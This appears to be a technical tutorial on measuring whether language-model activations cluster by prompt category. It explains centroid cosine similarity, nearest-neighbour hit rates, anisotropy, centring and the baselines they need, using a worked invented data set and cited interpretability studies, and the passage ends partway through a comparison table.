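# Testing whether a language model's activations cluster by prompt category: centroid cosine similarity, nearest-neighbour hit rates and their baselines

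## What is measured when activations are said to cluster

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To make a prediction, it computes a long series of vectors (lists of numbers) called activations, which anyone who has the model's weights can record. Researchers who study how these networks work inside often write prompts of several kinds, such as arithmetic, translation and moral questions, run each one through the model, and check whether prompts of the same kind produce similar activations. If they do, researchers say that the model's activations cluster by category.

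Claims that activations cluster by prompt category are usually based on two measures, the cosine similarity between the categories' average activations and the share of prompts whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same category. Both take little compute, but both can be high for reasons that have little to do with the categories. For example, all activations in a layer may share a large common component, or the prompts in a category may share their wording.

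### From a prompt to a point

The model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a vector to each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a typical model. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that is already there. If h(ℓ, t) stands for the vector at token position t after layer ℓ, then, in the form used by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*,

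h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ − 1, t) + attention output + MLP output.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes this vector as a running sum, also called the hidden state, activation vector or residual stream. An activation is the state of one layer at one token position for one prompt, but the word can also mean an average of such vectors over several positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, writes a layer's activations as a table with one column per token. Each column is a vector with 4,096 entries in Llama models, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), and 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b, the model used in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026).

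In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per vector, a 20-token prompt produces 640 vectors, or about 2.6 million numbers. To represent each prompt as a single point, the experimenter has to discard most of these numbers, and what remains depends on the layer and token position.

The layer matters because neighbours change with depth. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, fed 2,048 web texts to 24 open-weight models, kept the last token's activation at each layer, and found each text's ten nearest neighbours. For one text about ice climbing, the ten neighbours at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B were all different from the ten at layer 30. Layer 20 of another model, Gemma-2-9B, gave seven of the same ten as layer 10 of Llama, so the lists were not random. But many of the texts in those early lists ended with an invitation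 to follow someone on Twitter, so they may have been neighbours because they shared a stock phrase. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, found similar turnover in networks trained on protein sequences. Over the first 40% of the layers, a protein kept only about half of its neighbours from one layer to the next, compared with more than 90% in the long middle section of the larger models.

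Most experimenters either take the activation at the last token or average over all tokens. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) adds that the output depends only on the last token's vector, so whatever the task requires must end up there. Strictly, this argument applies only to the final layer, because at earlier layers the relevant information can still be at other positions and move to the last one later. Averaging, or mean pooling, gives every token equal weight, so it dilutes signals present in only a few tokens, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens, preserves such signals but is more sensitive to outliers.

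Comparisons of these methods have not found one that is best overall. In *Measuring Concept Content*, the last token worked best for detecting environmental text, and max pooling worked best for detecting text on social and governance matters. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that mean and max pooling behaved similarly across model families and that the last token was sometimes unstable. *PoolBench* (2026) evaluates 19 methods, including averages over only content words and over only named entities.

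The token position can even change what the groups have in common. Chat models wrap a user's instruction in a template that adds closing markers after it, so "the last token" can mean the last token of the instruction or of the markers. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of harmful instructions that a model refused, and separately those of harmless instructions that it accepted. They then used cosine similarity to measure which average was closer to the activations of each harmful instruction the model accepted and each harmless one it refused. At the end of the instruction, these exceptions were mostly closer to the average that matched their harmfulness. At the end of the markers, they were closer to the average that matched the model's response, though in Llama 2 this pattern became strong only in the later layers.

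The result also depends on the choice of prompts, which is easier to overlook. A prompt's nearest neighbour is the closest other prompt in the experiment, however far away it is. Arithmetic and translation prompts may separate cleanly even if addition and subtraction prompts would mix. Adding a category can also change the result, because some prompts may then have their nearest neighbour in the new category instead of their own. If 80% of nearest neighbours share a category, that figure applies only to the model, layer, position and prompt set tested.

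### Cosine similarity and distance

The arithmetic of closeness is the same in 4,096 dimensions as in two. Take the points p = (3, 4), q = (6, 8) and r = (4, 3). Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points:

- from p to q: √(3² + 4²) = 5
- from p to r: √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the arrows that run from the origin to the two points. To compute it, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

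- p and q: (18 + 32) / (5 × 10) = 1
- p and r: (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

The nearest neighbour of p is r by distance but q by cosine, because q, though twice as long as p, points in exactly the same direction. Cosine runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angle) to −1 (opposite directions) and does not depend on length. If every vector is first scaled to length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so both measures rank neighbours identically. Cosine also depends on the position of the origin. Adding the same vector to every point leaves all distances unchanged but changes the cosines, so a component shared by all activations can make unrelated prompts look alike.

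Wolfram and Schein rank neighbours by cosine similarity, while Valeriani and colleagues use Euclidean distance, so neighbour counts from the two papers are not directly comparable.

### From labelled prompts to a reported number

A typical experiment runs as follows.

1. Write the prompts and give each a category label.
2. Run every prompt through the model and store the activations of each layer.
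3. Reduce each prompt to one vector per layer, by taking the last token or by pooling.
4. If desired, transform the vectors: subtract their overall average, scale them to length 1, or compress them to fewer dimensions.
5. Compute the cosine or the distance for every pair. Sixty prompts make 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs.
6. Summarise. Either average the activations of each category and compare these averages (the centroids), or count how often a prompt's nearest neighbour has the same label.
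7. Compare the result with what chance, or the wording of the prompts alone, would give.

The model never receives the category labels. The experimenter first uses them in step 6, when averaging activations or counting matching neighbours. Without step 7, the resulting number can't be interpreted, because whether 40% of neighbours matching is high depends on the number of categories and on how similar the prompts' text already is.

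The optional transformations can change the activations drastically. In *The belief-action gap*, the researchers sampled 25,000 of 153,622 sentences of model reasoning, compressed each sentence's activation from 2,880 dimensions to 100 (keeping 78% of the variance), and scaled the results to length 1 before looking for groups. The choice of layer also affects the result. Wu and Varshney (2024), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, tested five open models on natural-language tasks and reported, for each, the layer where the groups agreed best with the task labels. The best of several dozen layers will look better than a typical one, so a fair baseline has to come from the same search over layers.

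### Three meanings of "cluster"

"The activations cluster by category" can mean any of these:

- Two prompts of the same category are, on average, nearer to each other than two prompts of different categories.
- The closest neighbours of a prompt mostly share its category.
- The points fall into separate groups, which an algorithm can find without the labels and which match the categories.

Prompts of the same task can be closer on average than prompts of different tasks even when no prompt's nearest neighbour shares its task. Suppose a model receives six prompts, which ask it to translate and to spell each of the words "cat", "bread" and "river". The horizontal coordinate of each activation depends on the word (0, 10 or 20) and the vertical coordinate on the task (0 for translation, 9 for spelling). Two prompts of the same task are then 13.3 apart on average, and two prompts of different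 tasks 13.9. Yet every prompt's nearest neighbour is the other prompt about the same word, at distance 9, because the closest prompt of the same task is 10 away.

Templates, fixed wordings that experimenters fill with different details to make several prompts, can produce the opposite. For example, four arithmetic prompts might lie on a line, two at 0 and 0.1 from one template and two at 10 and 10.1 from another, with two translation prompts at 5 and 5.1. Every prompt's nearest neighbour then shares its category, but two arithmetic prompts are on average 6.7 apart, further than the average of 5 between an arithmetic and a translation prompt. An algorithm that splits the points at large gaps would find three groups, although there are only two categories.

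*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports this kind of splitting. Its algorithm sorted prompts into groups without using labels, and every group contained prompts from a single task. However, three variants of one task in GPT-2 (completing a sentence with the right person's name) landed in separate groups, as did three variants of arithmetic in a Llama model. Someone who had labelled the variants would have considered this excellent clustering, but with only task labels they would have had to explain why one category formed several clusters.

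Categories can also differ without a gap between them. Zhang, Zhong and Yuan (2019), in *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms*, plotted the height and weight of 400 men and women. Records of the same sex tend to lie nearer together, but the two sexes overlap and form one cloud. DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points through chains of close neighbours, put all but two stray points into a single group. K-means, which divides the data into however many groups the user requests, produced two groups that matched the sexes only moderately, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.57 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match). Zhang and colleagues argue that a category label records what an item is but doesn't determine how the items are distributed.

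K-means returns groups whether or not the data have gaps, so a k-means result by itself is weak evidence for separate groups. *The belief-action gap* uses k-means to produce twelve groups, refers to them by number, and does not treat them as categories of meaning. Wu and Varshney use two senses of "cluster" in one paper. They compare k-means groups with task labels, and they also count how many of a prompt's nearest training examples share its task. Centroid cosines measure average closeness and hit rates measure the make-up of neighbourhoods, but neither tests for gaps.

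### Origins in brain imaging and statistics

Neuroscientists faced the same problem with patterns of brain activity. For *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001), Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues showed six people pictures from eight categories: faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled images. They used functional MRI to record the pattern of response across a brain region involved in recognising objects. They then split each person's data into even-numbered and odd-numbered runs and correlated the patterns from the two halves. If the response to chairs on even runs correlated more strongly with the response to chairs on odd runs than with the response to shoes, they counted a correct identification.

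The identification was correct in 96% of these pairwise comparisons. When a category's correlation with itself had to exceed its correlations with all seven others, the rate was 83%, against 12.5% by chance. Later researchers reduced the comparison to one score, the within-category correlation minus the between-category correlation. *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli* uses this score for faces and houses.

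Correlation is cosine similarity computed after subtracting from each vector the average of its own entries. Haxby and colleagues also subtracted, at every location in the brain, the mean response across all categories, which removed the response common to all the pictures. To check whether picture format mattered, they reanalysed an earlier experiment, matching responses to line drawings with responses to photographs. The category was identified correctly in 96% of pairs, even in cortex that did not respond most strongly to either category. The equivalent test for a language model compares prompts that share a task but differ in wording. Splitting the data into runs carries over less directly, because a model given the same prompt twice computes essentially the same activation, so the independent halves must contain different prompts.

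Counting neighbours has a separate origin in statistics. *Multivariate Two-Sample Tests Based on Nearest Neighbors* (Schilling, 1986) and *A Multivariate Two-Sample Test* (Henze, 1988) test whether two samples come from the same distribution by counting how many of each point's nearest neighbours belong to its own sample.

### An example with known ingredients

In a real model nobody knows beforehand how much of an activation depends on the category. An invented data set removes that uncertainty. Suppose an experimenter has 60 prompts in six categories of ten: arithmetic, translation, spelling, grammar, geography and moral questions. Each category comes from two templates, with five prompts per template. The activation x of prompt i in category g is a sum of three vectors:

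x(i) = m + c(g) + e(i)

- m is the common mean. It has length 10 and is the same for all 60 prompts.
- c(g) is the category offset. It has length 2 and is the same for the ten prompts of a category. The six offsets are at right angles to one another and to m.
- e(i) is noise specific to the prompt. It averages to zero, is independent from prompt to prompt, and has an expected squared length of 96.

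Perpendicular category directions keep the calculations exact, and a space of thousands of dimensions has room for seven of them. Real categories would be perpendicular only by coincidence, since grammar and spelling prompts, for example, probably have something in common. The formula has no term for the template, so prompts from the same template are no more alike than other prompts in their category.

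Since the offsets are perpendicular to the mean and the noise averages to zero, the expected squared length of an activation is 100 + 4 + 96 = 200. A typical activation therefore has a length of about 14. The common mean accounts for 50% of the expected squared length, the noise for 48%, and the category offset for 2%.

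## Cosine similarity between category averages

Let μ(g) be the centroid of category g, the average of its prompts' activations. Researchers report three related measures.

- **Centroid to centroid:** cos(μ(g), μ(h)) for each pair of categories. Six categories give a matrix with 15 different values, plus a diagonal of ones, because every centroid has a cosine of 1 with itself.
- **Prompt to centroid:** cos(x(i), μ(g)), the similarity of one prompt to a category's average. Zhao and colleagues used this measure for wrongly accepted and wrongly refused instructions.
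- **Within minus between:** the mean cosine over all pairs of prompts from the same category, minus the mean over all pairs from different categories. This measure needs no centroids. In the invented data set of 60 prompts, it compares 270 same-category pairs with 1,500 mixed pairs.

The matrix of centroid cosines does not show how widely the prompts in each category scatter. The nearest-neighbour hit rate in the next section depends on that scatter.

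### Why averages look alike

In the invented data set, two prompts from different categories share only the common mean m, so their expected dot product is its squared length, 100. Dividing by the expected squared length of an activation, 200, gives a cosine of 0.50. Two prompts of the same category also share an offset of squared length 4, so their cosine is 104 / 200 = 0.52. (These figures, like those below, divide expected dot products by expected lengths. The average cosine is very close to this ratio when the noise is spread over many dimensions.)

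A cosine of 0.52 within a category therefore means little on its own. The cosine between categories is 0.50, so the within-minus-between score is 0.02.

Centroids give much higher values. Averaging ten independent noise vectors reduces their expected squared length from 96 to 9.6, but it doesn't shrink the common mean at all. A centroid of ten prompts has an expected squared length of 100 + 4 + 9.6 = 113.6, and the dot product of two centroids is still 100, so their cosine is 0.88. With n prompts per category, the formula is

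cosine ≈ 100 / (100 + 4 + 96/n),

which approaches 100 / 104 = 0.96 as n grows. The activations are the same kind of activations throughout. Only the amount of averaging has changed.

If every activation has length 1, an exact identity connects the centroid cosine to the cosines between prompts. Let S(g, h) be the average cosine over all pairs with one prompt in g and one in h, and let S(g, g) be the same average within g, including each prompt paired with itself. Then

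cos(μ(g), μ(h)) = S(g, h) / √(S(g, g) × S(h, h)).

Here S(g, g) is (1 + 9 × 0.52) / 10 = 0.568, so the centroid cosine is 0.50 / 0.568 = 0.88. This high value is no evidence of similarity beyond the 0.50 and 0.52 used to compute it.

The dependence on n distorts comparisons between centroid cosines when categories differ in size. Two categories with 100 prompts each would have a centroid cosine of 0.95, while a category with 100 prompts and one with 10 would have 0.92, even though all the offsets are equally far apart. Drawing the same number of prompts from every category avoids this.

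A cosine of 0.88 between category averages is slightly lower than the roughly 0.91 expected between the averages of random groups of ten prompts, which the experimenter can form by shuffling the labels, as in a permutation test. A value this high therefore does not by itself show that the model represents the six categories almost identically.

### Prompts that count towards their own centroid

The prompt-to-centroid measure has a different problem, which is that it favours a prompt's own category even when the categories have no effect. In that case, every offset is zero, each activation is m plus noise, and the cosine between a prompt and another category's centroid is 0.68. The cosine with its own category's centroid is 0.75, because the prompt, including its noise, makes up one tenth of that centroid. Assigning each prompt to the nearest centroid would therefore give many correct assignments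 even though the labels are meaningless.

With the offsets restored, a prompt's cosine similarity is 0.66 to another category's average and 0.75 to its own category's average. Leaving the prompt out and averaging the other nine lowers the second value to 0.69. About three quarters of the apparent gap came from including the prompt in its own category's average.

Leave-one-out centroids correct this but introduce a small bias. A centroid of nine prompts is slightly noisier than one of ten, so with no category effect a prompt would look very slightly further from its own category than from the others. Using nine prompts for every centroid removes that difference. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by building their averages from instructions that the model handled as expected and then comparing the exceptions with those averages.

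Self-inclusion also appears in a widely used measure for individual words. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measures how similar the words in a sentence are in three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. It takes the cosine between each word's vector and the average of all the sentence's word vectors, then subtracts the average cosine between random pairs of words. The sentence average includes the word itself, but the baseline compares only single words. If ten words in a sentence have a cosine of 0.50 with one another, the same as random words, each has a cosine of 0.74 with their average. Subtracting 0.50 leaves 0.24, even though being in the same sentence has not made the words more similar.

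Leaving the word out reduces its cosine with the average to 0.67, which is still above 0.50 because an average of nine vectors is less noisy than a single one. A matched baseline would compare a word with the average of words from other places. Ethayarajh concluded that words in the same sentence are more similar than random words in every layer of BERT, but some of that difference would arise just from how the paper defines similarity within a sentence. The paper's measure of how similar one word is across sentences avoids this problem because it averages over pairs and never pairs a vector with itself.

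Instead of leaving one prompt out, the experimenter can split each category into two sets of five prompts, compute a centroid for each set, and compare centroids only across the two halves. Every comparison then involves different prompts, and the diagonal of the matrix contains the cosine between each category's two halves instead of ones. In the example, the cosine is 0.84 between halves of the same category and 0.81 between halves of different categories. Dividing 0.81 by 0.84 gives 0.96, the cosine that centroids of different categories would reach with unlimited prompts, so the split also shows how much noise has lowered the result.

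Haxby and colleagues compared halves of their brain-imaging data in the same way. With prompts, the split has to keep near-duplicates in the same half. If both halves contain the same template with a different number filled in, both centroids reflect the template's wording.

### Negative cosines that come from arithmetic

Experimenters can correct for a large common mean by subtracting an estimate of it, usually the grand mean, which is the average of all the centroids. This subtraction, called centring, removes the inflation but forces some similarities to be negative.

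Let d(g) be the centroid of category g after the subtraction, with C categories in total. The centred centroids add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero:

sum of |d(g)|² over all categories + sum of d(g) · d(h) over all ordered pairs of different categories = 0.

If every centred centroid has the same length L, the first sum is C × L². The second has C × (C − 1) terms, each equal to L² times a cosine. The average cosine must therefore be

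−1 / (C − 1).

Once centred, the category averages add up to zero. If they then have equal lengths, their mean pairwise cosine similarity is −0.2 for six categories. For two categories it is −1 whatever their lengths, because two vectors that add up to zero always point in opposite directions. A researcher therefore learns nothing about the model from finding that the centred averages of harmful and harmless prompts are exactly opposite.

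The formula holds whatever the activations contain. In the example, the offsets are perpendicular to one another, yet each pair of centred centroids has an expected cosine of −0.2. The expected cosine would still be −0.2 if the offsets were zero and the centroids differed only by noise. In real data, some pairs will lie above the average that centring forces and some below, and those differences can be informative, but the sign of a single cosine is not.

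The effect fades as the number of vectors increases, and 22 centred vectors of equal length have an average cosine of only −0.05 with one another. Hu and Ramachandran (2026) used centring in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, a study of compressing models by storing their weights at lower numerical precision. They recorded the activation of every attention head on 22 tasks, subtracted the mean across tasks, and grouped the tasks by the cosines between the resulting profiles. Five groups of tasks recurred across nine models, but a score that rates groupings without using labels favoured a simpler division into formal tasks and the rest. Centring alone would not produce the same groups across models, although properties of the task texts might.

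There are two ways to avoid the forced value. The first is to estimate the common mean from separate prompts. If that estimate were exact, the centred centroids in the example would have an expected cosine of 0, which is correct because their offsets are perpendicular. But the separate prompts must share whatever the experimenter wants to remove. If the six categories consist of questions and the reference prompts are encyclopaedia sentences, subtracting the reference mean leaves in the features that the questions share with each other but not with those sentences.

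The other way is to split each category in half and centre each half of the data on its own grand mean. If the labels have no effect, the expected cosine between category averages from different halves is zero, whether the categories are the same or different. With the example's offsets, it is 0.17 for same-category pairs and −0.03 for different-category pairs.

### How large the common mean is in real models

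The common mean accounts for half of the squared length in the invented data. In real models its share is often larger. Ethayarajh measured the average cosine between 1,000 randomly sampled words and found about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, rising to nearly 1 in the last of its 12 layers. Researchers call this property anisotropy, since the vectors favour some directions over others. Ethayarajh also explains why a raw cosine can mislead. If random words have a cosine of 0.99, then a cosine of 0.95 between two uses of the same word shows that context has made them less similar than random words.

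Newer and larger models also show high similarity between unrelated prompts. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (Park, Yoon et al., 2026) studied questions that mix two languages. Its baseline paired unrelated English questions with different answers and averaged the activations over each question's tokens, leaving out the surrounding chat template. The average cosine was 0.79 in Aya-Expanse-8B, about 0.87 in two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, and above 0.91 in all five Qwen models, reaching 0.98 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. All of these inputs were factual questions in English, so some of the similarity comes from that shared format and wouldn't appear among more varied prompts.

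Averaging over tokens probably contributes too. It removes token-specific variation and leaves what the tokens share, just as a centroid does with prompts. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, used the last token instead and measured a cosine similarity between random texts of 0.57 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.75 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Park and colleagues used different models and texts, so the comparison with their results is only suggestive. The difference between the two Qwen models does show that a baseline from one paper can't be used for another experiment, even within one family of models.

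### When a few coordinates decide the result

The common mean may lie almost entirely along a few of the vector's coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, tested this with 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate, so they could calculate how much each of the 768 coordinates contributed to the average cosine. In two of the later layers of XLNet, another early model, a single coordinate contributed 99% of the average cosine. In the last layer of GPT-2, the largest contribution from a single coordinate was 76%.

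A large coordinate does little harm if it is nearly constant, because it raises all the cosines and leaves their ranking mostly unchanged, but one that varies strongly can decide which pairs look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel distinguished these cases by deleting the dominant coordinates and checking how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. In the last layer of XLNet, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones after one coordinate was deleted. In the last layer of GPT-2, they explained 82% after one deletion and 23% after three.

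They then set individual coordinates to zero inside the models and measured how much the predicted words changed. The coordinates that dominated the cosine were not the ones that most affected the predictions, but they correlated strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation. If translation prompts are long and arithmetic prompts are short, a coordinate that tracks position could separate the centroids without representing anything about translation or arithmetic.

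High random-pair cosine and dominance by a few directions are separate properties, though many papers use the first to measure the second. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) object to this in *IsoScore*. In the statistical sense, a cloud of points is isotropic if its variance is equal in all directions, however far it is from the origin. The average random-pair cosine mostly reflects that distance. They give the example of flat clouds centred on the origin, with 1, 3 or 75 times as much variance in one direction as in the other. All of them count as perfectly isotropic by average cosine. In the most stretched cloud, nearly every pair has a cosine close to 1 or −1, and these values cancel in the average.

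An average cosine of zero after centring therefore does not mean that the individual cosines reflect the whole vector. Parupudi compares two models in which the one with the higher average cosine has its variance less concentrated in a single coordinate. In multilingual-E5-large, a model trained to compare texts, random pairs have an average cosine of 0.71, but the coordinate with the most variance accounts for only 0.2% of the total. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average is lower, at 0.57, but one coordinate accounts for 15% of the variance. Cosine similarity worked well on multilingual-E5-large but badly on Qwen2.5-7B.

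### What each correction discards

The simplest correction subtracts the random-pair baseline from every cosine, as Ethayarajh did separately for each layer. This makes layers easier to compare but doesn't change the within-minus-between score, because the baseline cancels. The baseline also has to match the measure. If random prompts have a cosine of 0.50 and two centroids have a cosine of 0.88, subtracting one from the other leaves 0.38, but that difference comes from averaging.

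Park and colleagues go further and stretch the remaining range. For a cosine s and a baseline b, they compute

(s − b) / (1 − b),

which maps the baseline to 0 and perfect similarity to 1. If b is close to 1, this greatly magnifies small differences. A gap of 0.01 between two cosines becomes 0.05 in Aya-Expanse-8B and 0.48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their score is a difference between two cosines, which can't exceed 2 in raw form, but after rescaling its average reaches 4.40 for one language. Within a layer the rescaling preserves order and sign, so it can't create a difference that wasn't there. Comparing sizes across models is riskier, since a small error in a baseline of 0.98 has a large effect. For the same reason, Park and colleagues plot the unscaled differences when they compare layers.

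For the invented data set, the corrections give these values:

| Calculation | Same category | Different categories |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of prompts, uncorrected | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Pairs of prompts, baseline of 0.50 subtracted | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Pairs of prompts, rescaled | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Pairs of prompts, grand mean subtracted | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Split-half centroids, uncorrected | 0.84 | 0.81 |
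| Split-half centroids, each half centred | 0.17 | −0.03 |

The last row has the widest gap because centring removes the common mean and averaging reduces the noise. Both values in that row would average zero if there were no category effect, which gives a clear reference point. The gap still grows with the number of prompts, so its size depends on the experiment as well as the model.

Centring discards everything the categories share, which is useful for studying how they differ. It is a drawback when testing whether the model handles them all similarly, because it removes any shared processing along with the irrelevant common mean. Centring also leaves the dominant directions of variance in place.

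Standardising deals with dominant coordinates by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates vary equally. Timkey and van Schijndel found that cosines agreed better with human judgements of word similarity after this step, and that the apparent decline in later layers disappeared. But a coordinate with almost no variation then counts as much as any other, even if its variation is noise. A coordinate that separates the categories sharply has a large standard deviation because of that separation, so standardising shrinks the difference the experimenter is looking for. Standardising also brings back the forced negative cosines, because it subtracts a mean.

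Rank measures replace each entry of a vector with its position in the order from smallest to largest, so an enormous coordinate counts only as the largest. Parupudi compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models by checking how well they reproduced the labels of sentence pairs, such as human similarity ratings. On the nine models whose variance was concentrated in a few directions, cosine's rank correlation with the labels averaged 0.32, and rank measures raised it by about 0.05. On the other ten, they made no difference. Ordinary correlation, which subtracts the average of a vector's own entries, ordered the pairs almost exactly as cosine did, so it can't replace subtracting the mean across prompts. Rank measures discard the sizes of the entries, and they can't fully remove a common mean that gives every activation a similar ordering of coordinates.

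Another option is to delete the directions with the most variance. On the nine concentrated models, deleting the ten highest-variance directions raised cosine's agreement with the labels from 0.32 to 0.42. Deleting ten random directions barely reduced the other measures' advantage over cosine, which supports the view that the highest-variance directions were responsible for that advantage. On the well-spread models, deleting the ten highest-variance directions lowered cosine's agreement with the labels by 0.014, because those directions carried useful information.

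These tests concern pairs of sentences, but in an experiment with prompt categories, the strongest direction might be the one that separates arithmetic from prose, and deleting it would hide the result. Picking whichever correction gives the clearest categories also inflates the result, just as picking the best layer does. It is safer to choose the correction beforehand and publish the uncorrected values next to the corrected ones.

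### Reading a published matrix

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports the cosine similarities between class centroids in an image network, where the same problems arise as in a language model. The network sorts small photographs into ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. It has 224 filters, which are units that respond to visual patterns, and a class's centroid is the vector of each filter's average response to that class's images. The cosines average about 0.86 among the vehicle classes, 0.85 among the animal classes and 0.72 between vehicles and animals. The lowest value for any pair of classes is 0.59.

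The cosine of 0.72 between vehicles and animals, such as trucks and frogs, could arise even if they shared nothing except that no response is negative. The network sets all negative responses to zero before the averaging, so class vectors have no negative entries and the cosine between any two of them cannot be negative. How high the cosines are by default depends on how the entries are distributed. For example, two long lists of independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1, have a cosine of about 0.75.

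The contrast of about 0.14 is better evidence. The averages draw on 10,000 images, so they contain little noise. Each value compares two different classes, so no image appears on both sides. In this network, vehicle classes resemble one another more than they resemble animal classes.

Centring would change these cosines considerably. If the ten class vectors had equal lengths and every cosine equalled its group's average, subtracting the grand mean would turn 0.86, 0.85 and 0.72 into about 0.37, 0.16 and −0.40. A reader might conclude from the uncentred values that the network represents vehicles and animals in much the same way, or from the centred values that it represents them as opposites. Neither conclusion follows, because both sets of values describe the same ten vectors.

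The contrast may also come from the photographs. Ships and aeroplanes often appear against blue backgrounds, and many animals against grass. Computing the same matrix from the raw pixels would show how much of the 0.14 is already present in the images.

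## The same-category hit rate of nearest neighbours

The hit rate is the share of prompts whose nearest neighbour has the same category. It doesn't require centroids, and it depends on how widely the prompts' activations are scattered.

### Definition and computation

For N prompts and one neighbour each,

H(1) = (number of prompts whose nearest neighbour has their category) / N.

With k neighbours, let s(i) be the number of prompt i's k nearest neighbours that share its category. Then

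H(k) = (1/N) × sum over all prompts of s(i)/k.

*Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (Marsili, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls the same-category hit rate kNN purity. The computation has five steps.

1. Compute the distance or cosine for every pair of prompts and arrange the values in an N × N table.
2. Exclude the diagonal. Every prompt is at distance zero from itself, so H(1) would otherwise be 100% for any data.
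3. Sort each row and keep the k closest prompts.
4. Compare their labels with the label of the row's prompt and record the share that match.
5. Average the shares over all prompts, and separately over the prompts of each category.

Hit rates per category are worth reporting because an overall rate of 80% can come from five categories at 96% and one at zero. Listing the neighbour's category for each miss also helps. Nearest-neighbour relations are not always mutual, so spelling prompts may have grammar prompts as their nearest neighbours while the grammar prompts' nearest neighbours are mostly other grammar prompts.

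An experimenter can score the same neighbour lists under several labellings. Marsili and colleagues did this with two models that process both text and images. They labelled text tokens from 12 datasets once by dataset and once by part of speech, with 12 balanced categories each time. The neighbours matched better by part of speech than by dataset. For image patches, they matched better by dataset than by the patch's average colour or its position in the image. Even when one labelling gives a high hit rate, another may fit the same neighbours better.

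### Why a tiny gap can give a high hit rate

In the invented data set, two prompts have an expected dot product of 104 and a cosine of 0.52 if they share a category, and 100 and 0.50 if they don't. Whether a gap of 4 is enough to make a same-category prompt the nearest neighbour depends on how much individual dot products fluctuate.

To calculate this, suppose that every noise vector has a squared length of exactly 96, is perpendicular to the common mean and the category offsets, and points in a random direction within a space of D dimensions. All activations then have the same length, so dot product, cosine and Euclidean distance rank neighbours identically. The dot product of two prompts is

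x(i) · x(j) = 100 + (4 if the categories match) + e(i) · e(j).

The last term averages zero and has a standard deviation of 96/√D, where D is the number of dimensions the noise is spread over. The standard deviation is 1.5 for 4,096 dimensions and about 13.6 for 50.

Each prompt has 9 candidates from its own category and 50 from the others, and it scores a hit if the best of the 9 beats the best of the 50. The highest of 50 random values typically lies about 2.2 standard deviations above their mean, and the highest of 9 about 1.5 above. The two cases turn out very differently:

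| Noise spread over | Best of 9, same category | Best of 50, other categories | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 dimensions | about 106 | about 103 | about 99% |
| 50 dimensions | about 124 | about 131 | about 26% |

Random labels would give about 15%. Both rows have the same expected cosines, between prompts as well as between centroids.

The hit rate measures how often the prompts ranked nearest to a given prompt share its category. It depends only on the order of the cosines, so it doesn't change if we subtract a random-pair baseline from every cosine or stretch the remaining range as Park and colleagues did. Centring the activations can change it, because centring alters some cosines more than others.

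A vector with 4,096 entries doesn't guarantee the favourable case, because real noise is rarely spread evenly. For uneven noise, D in the formula becomes an effective number of dimensions,

D = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances),

where the variances are taken along the noise's principal directions, which are perpendicular and uncorrelated. Parupudi's measurements on Qwen2.5-7B, in which a single coordinate held 15% of the variance, give some idea of realistic values. If the noise within categories were distributed like that, D could not exceed 1/0.15², or about 44. This also explains how deleting a few high-variance directions can raise a hit rate sharply. If those directions contain mostly noise, the remaining noise is both smaller and more evenly spread.

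Valeriani and colleagues measured a related quantity, the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the data. In their protein models it peaked at 20 to 32 in the early layers and then fell to between 5 and 7, although the largest model's vectors have 2,560 entries. Intrinsic dimension can be low for curved surfaces as well as flat ones, so it can't simply replace D. But these results show that the number of entries in a vector is a poor guide to how many directions the data use.

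### Other scores for the same question

Several other scores also compare activations with category labels, and their results can differ completely, as in the earlier example of six prompts on a line, with arithmetic at 0, 0.1, 10 and 10.1 and translation at 5 and 5.1.

| Score | What a high value means | Value for the six prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, one neighbour | The closest prompt usually shares the category | 100% |
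| k-nearest-neighbour accuracy | The most common category among k neighbours is usually right | 100% for k = 1, 0% for k = 3 |
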